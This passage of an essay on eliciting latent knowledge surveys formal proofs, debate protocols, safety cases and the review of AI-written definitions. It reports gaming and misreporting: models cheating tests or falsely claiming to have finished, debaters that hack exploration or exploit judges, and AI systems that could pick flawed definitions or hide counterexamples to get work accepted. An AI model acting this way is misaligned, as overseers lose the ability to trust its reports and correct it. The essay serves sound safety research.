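The rerun matters because entrants can fit a program to the networks they have seen. In the forum post *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out an entry that used exactly the same number of operations on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones. This is hard to explain by chance, though it doesn't prove that anyone cheated. ARC also warned that contestants could hack the software that counts operations, for example by changing the count in memory. For Phase 2,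 the organisers banned computation outside that software.

The leaderboard measures accuracy, and any method is allowed, including plain sampling. ARC expects the best methods to be mechanistic, but people judge that separately. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* reserve a prize, awarded at ARC's discretion, for the method that most improves understanding, and give less weight to fine-tuned constants and opaque code optimised by language models. The contest therefore checks the first two requirements of the MSP automatically and relies on people to check the third.

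Scoring by accuracy also requires knowing the right answer. The organisers can measure the average output of a neuron by taking enough samples, but they would have nothing to compare an estimate with for a catastrophe that happens once in 10¹⁸ runs. Good scores on quantities they can measure would make an estimator more credible on those they can't, but someone would still have to assume that it works the same way on both. ARC designed mechanistic estimates to avoid this kind of inference from seen to unseen cases.

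### Regularities in the data

A trained network also depends on its data, and explaining that data raises a further problem. David Matolcsi gives the example of a language model that predicts "Obama" after "Barack". The model is usually right because the two words usually appear together in its training text. Nobody could deduce this pattern from the weights alone, and deducing it from first principles would require an account of American politics. An explanation of the model's success apparently has to accept some regularities simply because people have observed them.

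It is hard to say which observed regularities an explanation should be allowed to use as premises. "This model predicts text well" is one, but an explanation that assumed it would be very short and no more informative than a test score. For the SmartVault, the corresponding premise would be that the predicted footage shows a diamond, which is true both when the diamond is safe and when it has been covertly stolen.

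Winer proposes treating the model and the data differently. He accepts measurement for the data, since nothing else can establish how often people ask a chatbot for homework help instead of relationship advice. Training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, possibly to the point of fooling them, but nothing has optimised the world that way. Researchers could therefore estimate the distribution of inputs from samples, then calculate mechanistically what the model does with it. For example, if they knew that the inputs followed a bell curve, they could estimate its centre from the samples and compute the model's average output over the whole curve.

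This division is sensible for homework questions, though ARC has spent very little time on it. It fits the SmartVault less well, because the vault's data include the behaviour of thieves, who try to fool the camera. A checker would also have to separate an explanation's premises about the world from those about the model, which would require a formal language for explanations that nobody has yet designed.

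## From a checked theorem to a trained model

Suppose that an AI system submits a theorem about ELK, Lean accepts the proof, and everyone agrees on the definitions of knowing and honesty. The owner of the vault still has to find out whether the theorem applies to her own system, because Lean can check that the theorem's conclusion follows from its conditions but not whether those conditions hold for that system.

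In the toy vault, for example, an author could prove that the human simulator always answers correctly if nobody tampers with the camera. The owner can rely on this theorem only if nobody tampers with the camera, and she can't find out from a proof whether anyone does.

For a trained model, the conditions would concern the mathematical description of the network, what training finds, how human judges behave, and which inputs the theorem covers. The closest existing machine-checked theorem comes from research on debate.

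### A machine-checked theorem about debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question in front of a human judge. Researchers hope the judge can settle a long argument by checking only the step the debaters disagree on. A theorem about debate can avoid the word "knows" by defining the right answer as the one a very long process of human checking would give.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves a theorem in which both the honest debater and the judge have realistic limits on their computation. One of its examples is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. She plans to find the existing studies, discard those with clear flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires human judgement.

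The Lean version calls the two debaters Alice and Bob, and the judge Vera.

1. Alice carries out the plan step by step and states how probable each outcome is. She might give a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study.
2. A random number that neither debater controls picks the outcome, using her probability.
3. Bob accepts the step or objects.
4. If he objects, the debate ends, and Vera puts that one question to human raters many times. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. Otherwise Bob wins.
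5. If Bob never objects, the outcome of the last step is the answer.

The theorem requires the plan to be robust to small changes in human judgement. A plan is K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of a "yes" to each question by at most δ changes the probability that the plan ends in "yes" by less than K · δ. A plan that picks one of a thousand questions at random and returns the answer has a K of about 1. A plan that requires a "yes" to all thousand has a K of over 600, because lowering the probability of each "yes" from 100% to 99.9% lowers the plan's chance of ending in "yes" from 100% to about 37%.

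Suppose that M is a K-Lipschitz plan with T steps. The theorem states:

If the right answer is "yes", an honest Alice gets a "yes" verdict with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. If the right answer is "no", an honest Bob keeps the probability of a "yes" verdict to at most 2/5, whatever Alice does. The number of human judgements is at most a constant times K².

The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power, while the honest one needs a number of steps that grows as K² · T · log T. Holding several debates and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable.

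The theorem's main attraction is that the number of human judgements doesn't depend on the plan's length. But with the constants printed in the paper, a plan with K = 1 needs about 20 million judgements of the disputed question. A tighter analysis might show that far fewer are enough, but the theorem describes how the number grows, not whether collecting that many judgements is practical.

### What Lean checked

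Irving (2023) announced the Lean version in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calling the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step". Irving's main purpose was to learn Lean 4. In the code, human judgement is an oracle, a function that takes a string of bits and returns "yes" or "no" with some probability. The debaters and the judge are programs that can query the oracle but cannot see how it works, so Irving can count how many queries each makes.

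*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description that accompanies the code, lists how the Lean theorem differs from the one in the paper. The Lean proof covers the correctness of the protocol's verdicts and the number of questions to the oracle, but not any other computing time or memory. The Lean theorem is slightly stronger because its definition of K-Lipschitz concerns one input at a time, whereas the paper's covers all inputs together. The constants also differ, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the formalised ones. This is sensible, because people easily make mistakes with constants that Lean would catch.

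The theorem that Lean checked shows that good strategies exist, but not that a trained model would use them. The check did not cover any neural network, training run or person. The theorem also cannot show that human judgement is right, because the oracle defines what is right. Honest debaters need to predict human judgements very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do.

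The most important condition for ELK is that a sufficiently patient person could have checked the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that very powerful systems may perform computations that no person could check, however patient. A theft that relies on a method beyond human understanding would be an example.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2023 protocol also requires Alice to write out her whole argument. In an older and quicker kind of debate, she splits her claim into parts, Bob picks one, and she splits that part again. They repeat this until a person can judge the remaining part. This older kind of debate is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

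Suppose Alice claims a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so they know one of her claims is false. But they would have to factor the number to find out which one, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. Bob will almost certainly pick a range without a factor and lose.

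*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) has Bob estimate probabilities instead. If there are ten ranges and he has no idea which one contains the factor, he gives each a 10% chance. Alice must then pick a range where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she gains very little.

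This protocol needs a new assumption, called stability. Changing the probability of each part by less than ε must change the probability of the conclusion by less than ρ · ε, where ρ is less than 1. Otherwise Bob could defeat a correct argument by slightly doubting every part of it. For example, if an argument needs all of its 100 parts to be true, a 1% doubt about each reduces the probability of the conclusion to about 37%. Stability protects an honest Alice from losing, but it isn't needed to stop a dishonest Alice from profiting on average, as long as Bob plays well.

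The main result is about an equilibrium in which Alice commits to her best strategy, given that Bob will choose his best reply. If the arguments are stable and Alice can answer every question that comes up in them, her answers in any such equilibrium are right with probability greater than 1 − 4ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Lean with rejecting one author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

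To make arguments stable, they suggest replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, because otherwise the vote can be wrong. They warn that asking the judges more questions isn't enough to verify this independence. In the SmartVault, ten cameras might look like ten pieces of evidence, but a plan that tampers with software they all share would corrupt all ten.

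### What else a developer would have to show

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what would connect such a theorem to a real system. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, marked what evidence each claim would need and where they had none.

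| What the developer has to show | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|
| Models with realistic computing power could play the debate game nearly as well as possible | A proof |
| With such play, debate gives nearly the same answers as the full process of human checking | A proof |
| Training has settled down | Rewards have levelled off and the outputs look reasonable |
| Training has settled on the best way to play | Some ideas, but nothing adequate yet |
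| Small errors in the probabilities don't change the answers | Nothing yet |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates |
| The model stays honest in use | Continued training while it is in use |

Proofs can support only the first two claims, even if all the mathematics works out. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case on this basis.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also criticizes how alignment researchers use safety cases. Engineers in safety-critical industries develop a safety case throughout a system's life, to find hazards and reduce them, but alignment researchers have mostly written theirs to justify deploying a finished system. An engineer who started the safety case earlier could design the system to meet a theorem's conditions, which may be easier than showing afterwards that it happens to meet them.

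### The description of the network

A theorem about a network describes a mathematical object that is supposed to match what runs on the chips. That object is usually defined with exact real numbers, but computers round. In the standard 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶ again, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of numbers at a time, and the result can depend on the order in which the chip adds them.

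Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that conclusions based on treating these numbers as real numbers will be irrelevant. This objection is a little too strong, because a theorem with enough margin for error can still hold after rounding, and an author could also describe the rounding in Lean. But someone would still have to test whether the chips and software behave as described.

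Higher-level descriptions are harder to support. A theorem about ELK might assume that the predictor has one variable for the diamond and another for what the owner believes. Researchers could look for these variables with probes, or by changing parts of the model's internal state and observing the effect. Their results would be experimental and cover only the inputs they tried. Using the network's weights as the description avoids this assumption but makes the proofs too long, as happened even with small transformers.

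Some modelling assumptions are easy to satisfy, however. For example, the 2023 debate protocol lets the players question independent copies of each other. An engineer can create such a copy by running the same model again without the earlier messages.

### What training finds

The candidate theorem for ELK states that the training method produces an honest reporter. To prove this, someone would have to show what gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps, does to a very large network. It is much easier to assume that training finds the best reporter by some measure and then prove that the best one is honest. But Christiano and colleagues rejected the simplest strategy in 2021 because they could not tell whether training would find the direct translator or the human simulator. Assuming what training finds could therefore leave the whole problem unsolved.

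The debate theorems leave the same gap. To show that Bob has a good reply to a dishonest Alice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a procedure that improves his probabilities step by step. Each step needs the true answers, so nobody could run the procedure. The proof establishes only that a good and fairly small Bob exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell from Alice's average reward whether training has succeeded. This works if Bob plays well, but a weak Bob could let a dishonest Alice earn a high reward.

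Buhl and colleagues are most worried about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would reward, so that training doesn't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a certain good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Rewards would level off, and training would look finished. One possible test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. Another idea is to use ARC's heuristic explanations to predict whether training stopped at an equilibrium or because the models had failed to explore.

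Experiments can show whether debate works with present models. *debate with self play best of n optimization* reports tests in which a debater makes several attempts and keeps the best, as a substitute for training that takes less compute. With ten attempts, accuracy rose by 20–40%. In some cases, the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, though longer debates made this harder. The tests used tasks such as programming and formal proof, where researchers can find out who was right, which isn't possible for some questions.

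### How the judge behaves

The 2023 theorem treats inconsistent human answers as random variation around the right probability. If 75% of people see a flaw in a study, 75% is the right probability by definition. But people also make systematic mistakes, and asking more people doesn't help if a convincing fake fools them all.

Buhl and colleagues would have to support the claims that the judges make few systematic errors about the world and that the model imitating the judges during training makes few systematic errors about them. Trial debates could provide evidence for the first claim in mathematics, where people can compare the verdicts with the truth. Buhl and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to subjects where people can't make that comparison. The imitation model could also misrepresent the judges deliberately, perhaps to help the system being trained, so someone would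 need to test whether it is capable of that.

Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) makes the assumption about judges more precise. Suppose people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. If Bob may overrule their answers on that many questions, Alice can win only with an argument that holds under any such set of errors. An author could write this condition in Lean. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked how to measure ε by experiment without true answers to compare with the human ones.

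A developer could find some errors by comparing quick judgements with those of a larger team that has more time, but this would not reveal a covert theft that the larger team also misses. The fraction of judgements that are wrong also depends on which questions people count. If people are wrong about one ordinary question in a thousand, but dishonest debaters learn to steer every debate towards the questions people get wrong, the judges could be wrong every time.

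### The inputs covered

The result for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over some distribution of questions. If ε is 0.01, up to 4% of Alice's answers can be wrong, and these could include every answer about a covert theft. The guarantee also applies only if the questions in use are like those in the theorem. Developers can compare new questions with old ones, but thieves may learn to look for situations that nobody has sampled.

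Buhl and colleagues deal with this by continuing to train the model while people use it. They limit the safety case to low-stakes settings, where a few decisions can do only a little damage. If each decision can lose at most £1,000 and engineers retrain the model after every 100 decisions, the model can lose at most £100,000 before they correct it. The SmartVault is a high-stakes setting, because a single bad plan can lose the diamond. In high-stakes settings, the developer would need separate evidence that the model won't behave differently after training, and Buhl and colleagues have only initial ideas for that.

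A theorem that covers every possible input, which ARC's worst-case standard requires, would avoid these difficulties. But it would have to specify an honest answer for every input, including those where human concepts no longer apply. If the theorem excludes these inputs, someone has to check whether the system ever receives one.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers to write their assumptions about the world into the proof. They propose systems with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. If no such proof is available, the verifier may give a bound on the probability of failure.

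In the vault example, the world model could have a variable for the diamond's location, and the specification could require the diamond to stay inside. The verifier would then check each plan, and the owner would not need to ask the predictor anything. But if the world model leaves out a kind of theft that the predictor can forecast, the verifier may approve a plan that allows it.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machines will have to learn the world model for very complex surroundings. Someone would then have to establish that the model's variable for the diamond tracks the diamond, which is much the same problem as ELK. The same problem arises when they consider requiring that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. They note that verifying this specification would take a reliable way to extract beliefs from an AI system. A solution to ELK would therefore help build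 some guaranteed safe systems, but the guaranteed safe approach does not supply that solution.

They accept that a world model may be wrong and propose including that uncertainty in the guarantee. In a simple case, a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. The formula is easy to check in Lean, but ε has to come from observation.

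A world model can predict well and still be unsafe to rely on. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, explains that errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic one that a verifier can work on. It cites research in which the error from simplifying a learned world model can be measured. This could make ε easier to estimate in familiar situations, but the estimate may not hold for a new kind of theft.

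Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part scheme only moves the problem, because developers now have to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. His example is a proposal to require proof that DNA is safe for people before a machine makes it. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that physics alone can't settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from data.

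Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This helps someone reviewing an AI-written proof see what she would have to believe, but it doesn't give her any evidence for believing it. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification as one method among several, so the two sides disagree mostly about how much to claim for it.

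Some supporters of formal methods make a narrower case that avoids the step from theorem to model. They would prove that ordinary programs around the neural network, such as the software that confines an AI system or controls who can log in to a computer, meet their specifications. They don't try to prove anything about the network itself, which they think would take far too much work. They regard this as one layer of protection among several, because an attacker can still exploit whatever the specification leaves out.

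In the SmartVault, engineers could prove that no command in a plan can change the memory of the camera's software. If the hardware works as described, the proof would rule out one kind of tampering, whatever the predictor knows and however it was trained. A thief could still hold a photograph in front of the lens, and the owner would still need an honest reporter to find out.

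## Who judges definitions that an AI has written

An AI system that submits a theorem about ELK will probably also have written the theorem's definitions, and someone has to decide whether they are the right ones. Supporters of machine-checked proofs think people can do this because they would have little to read.

### Reading the statement instead of the proof

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. The proof takes hundreds of pages, and few people could check all of it, but the claim fits on one line. If someone wrote the proof in Lean, a reader would only have to confirm that the Lean statement matches that line. Miranda uses this example to argue that people can oversee very long arguments by AI systems if they understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, and let the kernel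 check the rest.

This can save a great deal of reading. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library that AI agents produced mostly by formalising research papers on subjects such as auctions and voting. The library covers 20 papers in full and 4 in part, and has 986,391 lines. The proofs for one paper can exceed 100,000 lines, but each paper also has a compact file that contains only its definitions and theorem statements.

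Miranda admits that comparing a formal statement with the intended one is still hard, and thinks a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. This seems right for the SmartVault, since an owner with no proof would at least stay cautious. He is otherwise very optimistic, expecting that mathematics can express most of what people care about, even love, and that many oversight problems then reduce to asking the right question.

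Resolution, a research organisation co-founded by Geoffrey Irving, also bets on theory. Its founders write that a proof is worth a thousand experiments because it is a better filter for promising automated research.

### When the definitions are the research

Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually favourable example, because people learn its definitions at school. Mathematicians agreed on the meaning of the statement for centuries before anyone could prove it. In ELK, finding a definition of "knows" is a large part of the research.

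An AI-written definition could be hard to judge even if it were only one line long. The definition of knowing as assigning a probability of exactly 1 was very short, but every reporter counted as honest under it.

Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions. He thinks AI systems can suggest ways to formalise a concern but cannot yet judge whether a suggestion captures it, and in March 2026 he did not expect this to change within 18 months. People who favour formal methods also see the difficulty. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* proposes using formal methods to audit the work of untrusted AI systems, but concedes that writing specifications is very hard even for experts. One commenter replied that better tools would only move the difficulty to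 judging whether the specification describes the right thing.

Rewarding an AI system for proofs makes this worse, because a flawed definition is often easier to prove things about. Suppose a system drafts 100 definitions of "knows" that all look right to reviewers, but 5 have a flaw that makes the theorem easy to prove. The system can prove the theorem for 90% of the flawed definitions but only 1% of the 95 adequate ones, and it submits whatever it can prove. On average, it will submit 4.5 theorems with flawed definitions and 0.95 with adequate ones. More than four fifths of the submitted theorems are then worthless, although only 5% of the drafts were flawed. The system does not have to intend this. If developers also train it on its successes, it will learn to write more flawed definitions.

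The pressure would be greatest if the honest theorem had no proof. This is possible, since Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. Bowkis and colleagues cite results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Newer models may behave better, and writing a definition differs from writing code, but a system that has to produce a proof and cannot has a similar incentive to change the task.

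### Three ways to divide the work

People don't have to let an AI system write the definitions. They can share the work with it in at least three ways, and what they have to check is quite different in each.

| Division of labour | What people have to get right | Result of a mistake they miss | Best possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write the specification and AI proves it | Their own specification | Trust in a bad strategy | A solution |
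| AI writes the specification and the proof, and people review | Every definition and assumption in the theorem | Trust in a bad strategy | A solution |
| People formalise a strategy and AI looks for counterexamples | One example at a time | Rejection of a good strategy | A refuted strategy |

**People write the specification.** A commenter on *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* suggests that a researcher first write a Lean specification with a language model's help, then send agents to meet it in a separate session. The agents could not loosen the definitions, because the researcher would already have fixed them. The commenter hopes this would leave almost no room for cheating, since the specification would measure exactly what the researcher wanted.

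A machine-checked proof shows what people want it to show only if the specification is right. If the specification has a gap that allows a shorter proof, a capable prover will probably find the gap. A more basic problem for ELK is that people have not managed to write the specification. If they did, and the prover found no proof, they could not easily tell whether the strategy was bad, the specification too strict or the prover too weak.

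When an AI writes both the definitions and the proof, nobody has to wait for a human specification, but the AI chooses the definitions and benefits from ones that make the proof easy. Reviewers have to catch every important flaw in the definitions.

**AI looks for counterexamples.** The AI system plays the breaker in ARC's game. If the strategy were to train a reporter on human labels from episodes without tampering, the system could give one counterexample, the covert theft in the toy vault, which anyone can check by hand.

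The reviewers also only have to agree that the predictor knows about the theft in this case, not on a definition of "knows" that works everywhere. This is how Christiano and colleagues could reject so many strategies without a definition. Rewarding a system for counterexamples also creates safer incentives. The system might exploit a slip in the formalisation, but it would have to show reviewers an example that looked silly, and they could fix the slip.

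*GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of how little a reader may have to check. It formalises papers on a theoretical question about language models: when can a program that sees examples from an unknown language, meaning a set of strings, go on to produce new ones? One published proof uses an ordered list of languages. For each language, it stores a group that contains that language and otherwise only earlier ones, choosing the group whose languages have the largest finite overlap. According to the proof, the stored group remains the best choice as the list grows.

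The counterexample consists of two infinite languages, A and B, with no strings in common. When A is the only language on the list, no group has a finite overlap, so the proof stores nothing for A. B then goes onto the list ahead of A. The overlap of A and B has size zero, which is finite, so the proof should now have stored the pair, but A's entry is still empty. A reader can follow this in a few minutes without knowing the field. The theorem still holds, because Li and Zhang completed the proof with a weaker claim.

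A search for counterexamples cannot show that a strategy works, however, because it may miss one. A system that wanted people to adopt a bad strategy could also withhold a counterexample it had found. Ruling out every counterexample would take a proof about all predictors, which would need a general definition of "knows". The search is still a good use of AI systems because it could save people years of work on a strategy that fails.

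### How two projects check AI-written Lean

Both of these projects have people check formal statements that AI systems wrote, and both have advantages that an ELK project would lack.

Garg designed his workflow for researchers who want to formalise their own papers without learning Lean. Agents extract the definitions and theorems from a paper and write the Lean code. A language model then checks whether each claim in the paper has a corresponding Lean statement and whether the translation is accurate, and audits the result as a whole. The workflow also gives human readers a diagram of how the paper's statements depend on one another, a report on any assumptions the agents added and any mistakes they found in the paper, and a dashboard where a person can judge whether each translation is correct and record the verdict.

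This is a sensible use of a reviewer's time, but Garg acknowledges two weaknesses. Checking the translations still takes people who know Lean, although the workflow is meant for people who don't. People also haven't validated the shared library of definitions that many papers use, so a theorem statement in a paper's compact file may look right but depend on a definition that no person has checked. Garg contrasts this with a separate library by Bei and others, in which a human Lean expert writes the main definitions and statements and a language model only helps with proofs. That approach is slower, but the definitions are more trustworthy.

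Of the 20 papers that Garg's agents formalised in full, 14 were his own. He knew what he had meant by each definition in those papers, so he was about as good a judge as anyone could be of whether the agents had captured it. An AI-written definition of "knows" has no human author who could check it in this way.

Mayer (2026), in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, describes a workflow in which AI systems did more of the mathematics. The paper compares two compact ways of describing a string of n letters. One builds the string by interleaving shorter strings, taking a letter from each in turn. The other gives some letters directly and copies the rest, using rules that fill evenly spaced positions with letters from earlier evenly spaced positions. Kosoy, who introduced both, had proved that the copying description is at most about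 n^(1/3) times as long as the interleaving one, and asked whether this bound could be improved. According to the paper, the right exponent is 1/4.

AI agents found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. Agents built on models from two companies reviewed each other's work. Mayer chose the questions and selected the results. He read and edited the main text, reviewed the proofs in the appendix, and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. The project's documentation also lists where the Lean versions differ in form from the text, so other readers know where to look.

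The most important definitions came from Kosoy's earlier paper, so Mayer could compare the Lean code with them. Proving both an upper and a lower bound also protects against a mistake in the definitions that would make one of the bounds trivial. Suppose the Lean definition had left out the requirement to copy from an *earlier* position. A single rule could then describe any string by copying every letter from its own position. The upper bound would be trivially true, and Lean would accept the proof. But the lower bound states that some strings need copying descriptions almost n^(1/4) times as long as their interleaving ones. With the faulty definition, this would be false, so it could not be proved.

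In ELK, proving only that some training method works is like proving the upper bound alone. An author could test the definitions in the same way by also proving that some tempting method fails.

### Testing a definition

Reviewers who have nothing to compare a definition with can still test it. They could require three kinds of proof, each of which Lean can check.

**Known bad reporters fail.** The AI system would have to prove that both the human simulator and a reporter that always answers "yes" are dishonest under its definition. This would rule out the empty definition of honesty and the behavioural definition of deception under which the human simulator deceives nobody. Reviewers should also ask for a proof that a good reporter meets the definition, since a definition that no reporter can meet is also useless.

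Sometimes one proof can cover a whole family of bad reporters. In the toy vault, a safe diamond and a covert theft produce the same picture, but the right answers are "yes" and "no". Any reporter that uses only the picture gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. The real SmartVault is harder because a person sees the planned actions as well as the footage, and the actions may determine what happens to the diamond. A human simulator fails there only because people cannot work out the consequences, so a proof would need a formal account of what people can work out.

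The main weakness of this test is that it covers only the bad reporters somebody has thought of. For example, reviewers who tested only for a reporter that imitates an ordinary watcher would have missed the breaker's later reporter, which imitates a watcher who checks for all hundred flaws.

**Required consequences hold.** Reviewers can list facts that any good definition should imply and ask for a proof of each. For a definition of "knows", they might require that the toy predictor knows the diamond is gone during a covert theft, and that a hard drive that only stores the planned actions does not know this. This is a good way to catch slips. In Miller's project, for example, nobody could have proved that there is a test function other than the zero function, and the failed attempt would have exposed the faulty definition.

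The requirements can also cover how definitions relate to each other. Li and Zhang's library has three definitions of success for a program that learns to produce new strings. In the strictest, the number of examples the program needs is the same for every language. In the next, the number may depend on the language, but not on the order of the examples. In the loosest, the time it takes may depend on both. In Lean, the definitions differ mainly in the order of "for every" and "there is", which is easy to get wrong. Li and Zhang prove that, for infinite languages, each stricter definition implies the looser ones. Many mistakes in the order would make one of these proofs impossible.

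A definition can imply everything on the list and still be bad in cases the list doesn't cover. An AI system that knows the list could write a definition with a special clause for each item. Reviewers could make this harder by keeping some requirements secret until the system has submitted its definition.

In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several very different definitions of what a person can compute by following rules. These turned out to be equivalent, which is one reason to think they captured the right idea. Reviewers could likewise have separate groups define "knows" and ask for a proof that the definitions agree. One group might define it by what an efficient program can extract from the model, and another by what drives the model's behaviour. Requiring this proof would catch a mistake that only one group made.

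A proof that two definitions agree would not catch a mistake that both groups made, which is more likely if both groups are copies of the same model. Having different model families review each other's work, as Mayer did, should help somewhat. The proof can also depend on a condition that excludes the cases where the definitions differ. In the toy vault, "the diamond is present" and "the picture shows a diamond" are equivalent if nobody tampers with the camera, so an equivalence proved under that condition would treat the two reporters as the same. Two definitions can also be equivalent because, under both, no predictor ever knows anything.

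This test may be most useful when it fails. If two definitions disagree, Lean can help produce a specific case in which one counts the predictor as knowing something and the other does not. People are probably better at judging such a case than a definition in general.

Reviewers also have to make sure that the final theorem uses the definition they approved. Li and Zhang store a fingerprint of every definition and statement that a person has checked. If one changes later, the library marks the affected checks for review and leaves the others in place. They also separate checking that a theorem's statement matches the paper from checking that a formal algorithm matches it, which is more demanding. An ELK theorem would need both checks, because the training method is an algorithm.

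### What AI systems have done as researchers

AI systems might eventually become good enough at research that people could trust the definitions they choose, but most of the evidence so far concerns other kinds of work.

Some of the best results come from Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). For each of ten faults, such as sycophancy, they ran five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. Each score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method failed outright if it clearly damaged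 the model's general abilities.

For each fault, the best-scoring method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' work with 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest.

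All of this depended on having a score. One of the ten faults was deception, described as stating something the model "privately knows to be false". The benchmark makers had already chosen how to measure what a model privately knows, so the agents did not have to decide that themselves. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise, which suggests that passing a single test is not enough reason to accept a definition.

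*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on work that has no automatic score. The research questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, so the agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 used general-purpose tools and did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Kirgis and colleagues also read the full records of the agents' work and found that the agents had sometimes violated their instructions.

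This is closer to what ELK would require, because reviewers had to judge whether the research was any good. But there were only two papers, and the reviewers may have been hard on approaches that differed from their own. As Gusev and Bernal Neira point out, a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, and developers have since released stronger ones. So the rejections do not show that AI systems can't do conceptual work. The reviewers had also already worked on the same questions, an advantage that nobody reviewing an AI-written definition of "knows" will have, so even a string of acceptances would not have shown that people can recognise good conceptual work.

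### Evaluating conceptual work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith explains why such work may be harder to hand over. He distinguishes research that aims to improve a number, ordinary science, and conceptual research. He counts mathematics as ordinary science because people have reliable ways to check it. In conceptual research, people can't rely mainly on experiments and formal checks, so they have to think the question through. His examples are philosophy, predicting the future and some political debates, in which people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress.

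An ELK theorem would combine a mathematical proof with a largely conceptual definition of "knows". Requiring the proof to be machine-checked therefore covers the part that people could already judge fairly well.

Carlsmith is still hopeful, and thinks people should first automate the research that they can check by experiment or formal methods, then use those AI researchers to find better ways of evaluating the rest. He also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. For definitions, one could give an AI system problems in areas where experts already agree on the right definition, see how often it finds that definition, and study whether this ability carries over to new areas. This would be useful evidence, but much weaker if the system might be scheming, which for Carlsmith means deliberately working against people to gain power. Such a system could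 choose good definitions whenever experts could check them and bad ones for ELK. Finding out whether it had done so would require something like a solution to ELK.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more pessimistic, and thinks alignment research may be harder to automate, however much effort people put in, because developers can judge it only by fallible human opinion. They can judge research on making AI more capable by its results, ultimately by how much money the systems earn.

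In *Automation collapse*, Irving, Korbak and Hilton describe three ways to use AI systems to develop a method for training safe AI, and ask how people could ever validate such research.

- People write the method and AI systems fill in details that cannot make it unsafe.
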